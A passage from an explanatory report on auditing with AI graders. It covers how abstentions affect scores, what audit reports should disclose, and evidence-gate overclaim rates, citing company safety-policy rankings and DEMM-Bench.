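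The choice of documents also affected the ranking. An earlier edition of the assessment covered all public material, including research papers. The new one covers only the policies, partly because large companies publish more and would benefit if all of it counted. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The two assessments measure different things, so both could be right, but a reader who sees only the percentages could easily miss the difference.

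### What an audit report should disclose

The short table below gives most of what a reader needs to judge the audit result for the hypothetical grader that abstained on 80 of 1,000 cases.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 510 pass, 410 fail, 80 "cannot tell", 0 "not present" |
| Unreadable replies | 0 after one repeat |
| Reasons for abstaining | 60 pages lost in conversion, 20 documents not supplied |
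| Score with abstentions skipped | 510/920 = 55% |
| Score with abstentions counted as failures | 510/1,000 = 51% |
| Range based on the recorded abstentions | 51% to 59% |
| Test on 100 undecidable cases | 40 abstentions, 45 failures, 15 passes |
| Test on 100 decidable cases | No abstentions, no errors |
| Range after allowing for guesses | About 48% to 68% |

The gap between the two scores shows how much the treatment of abstentions matters, and the last range shows how much the guesses matter. That range is an estimate. With 100 undecidable test cases, an observed abstention recall of 40% is compatible with a true recall of about 31% to 50%, so the audit could contain from 160 to 260 undecidable cases. The estimate also relies on the test cases resembling the gaps in the real files, because graders that recognise a blank page may not notice that a single payslip is missing.

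An audit report should name the exact model, quote the instructions word for word, and state how many times the grader answered each case and how the auditor combined the answers. Bin Safi's proposed minimum for reporting includes these details. The report should also include any rule added after grading began. In one of Bin Safi's sets, three decisions made after the first round of labelling raised the share of replies counted as non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, although the replies had not changed.

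If an evidence gate decides which cases reach the grader, the audit report should also include the gate's error rate. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures this as the *overclaim rate*, the share of cases in which a check wrongly reports that the evidence is sufficient. The benchmark uses 64 synthetic cases, built from the records that AI agents leave behind, to test whether those records establish facts such as who acted and with what authority. Simple programs that only checked for the existence of an activity log overclaimed in 75% of the cases. Solozobov's own method, which looks for each fact separately, never overclaimed, but its average accuracy was only 56%. The report should therefore give the gate's over-abstention rate alongside its overclaim rate.

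Finally, readers should be able to check individual verdicts. Stelling and colleagues published a score, the reasoning and any relevant quotations for all 780 company-criterion pairs. Anyone who disagrees with scoring silence as zero can find the zeros and recalculate the result. In a benefits audit, privacy would rule out publishing the files, but the office could still give each claimant the verdicts on their own claim and a list of the missing documents.
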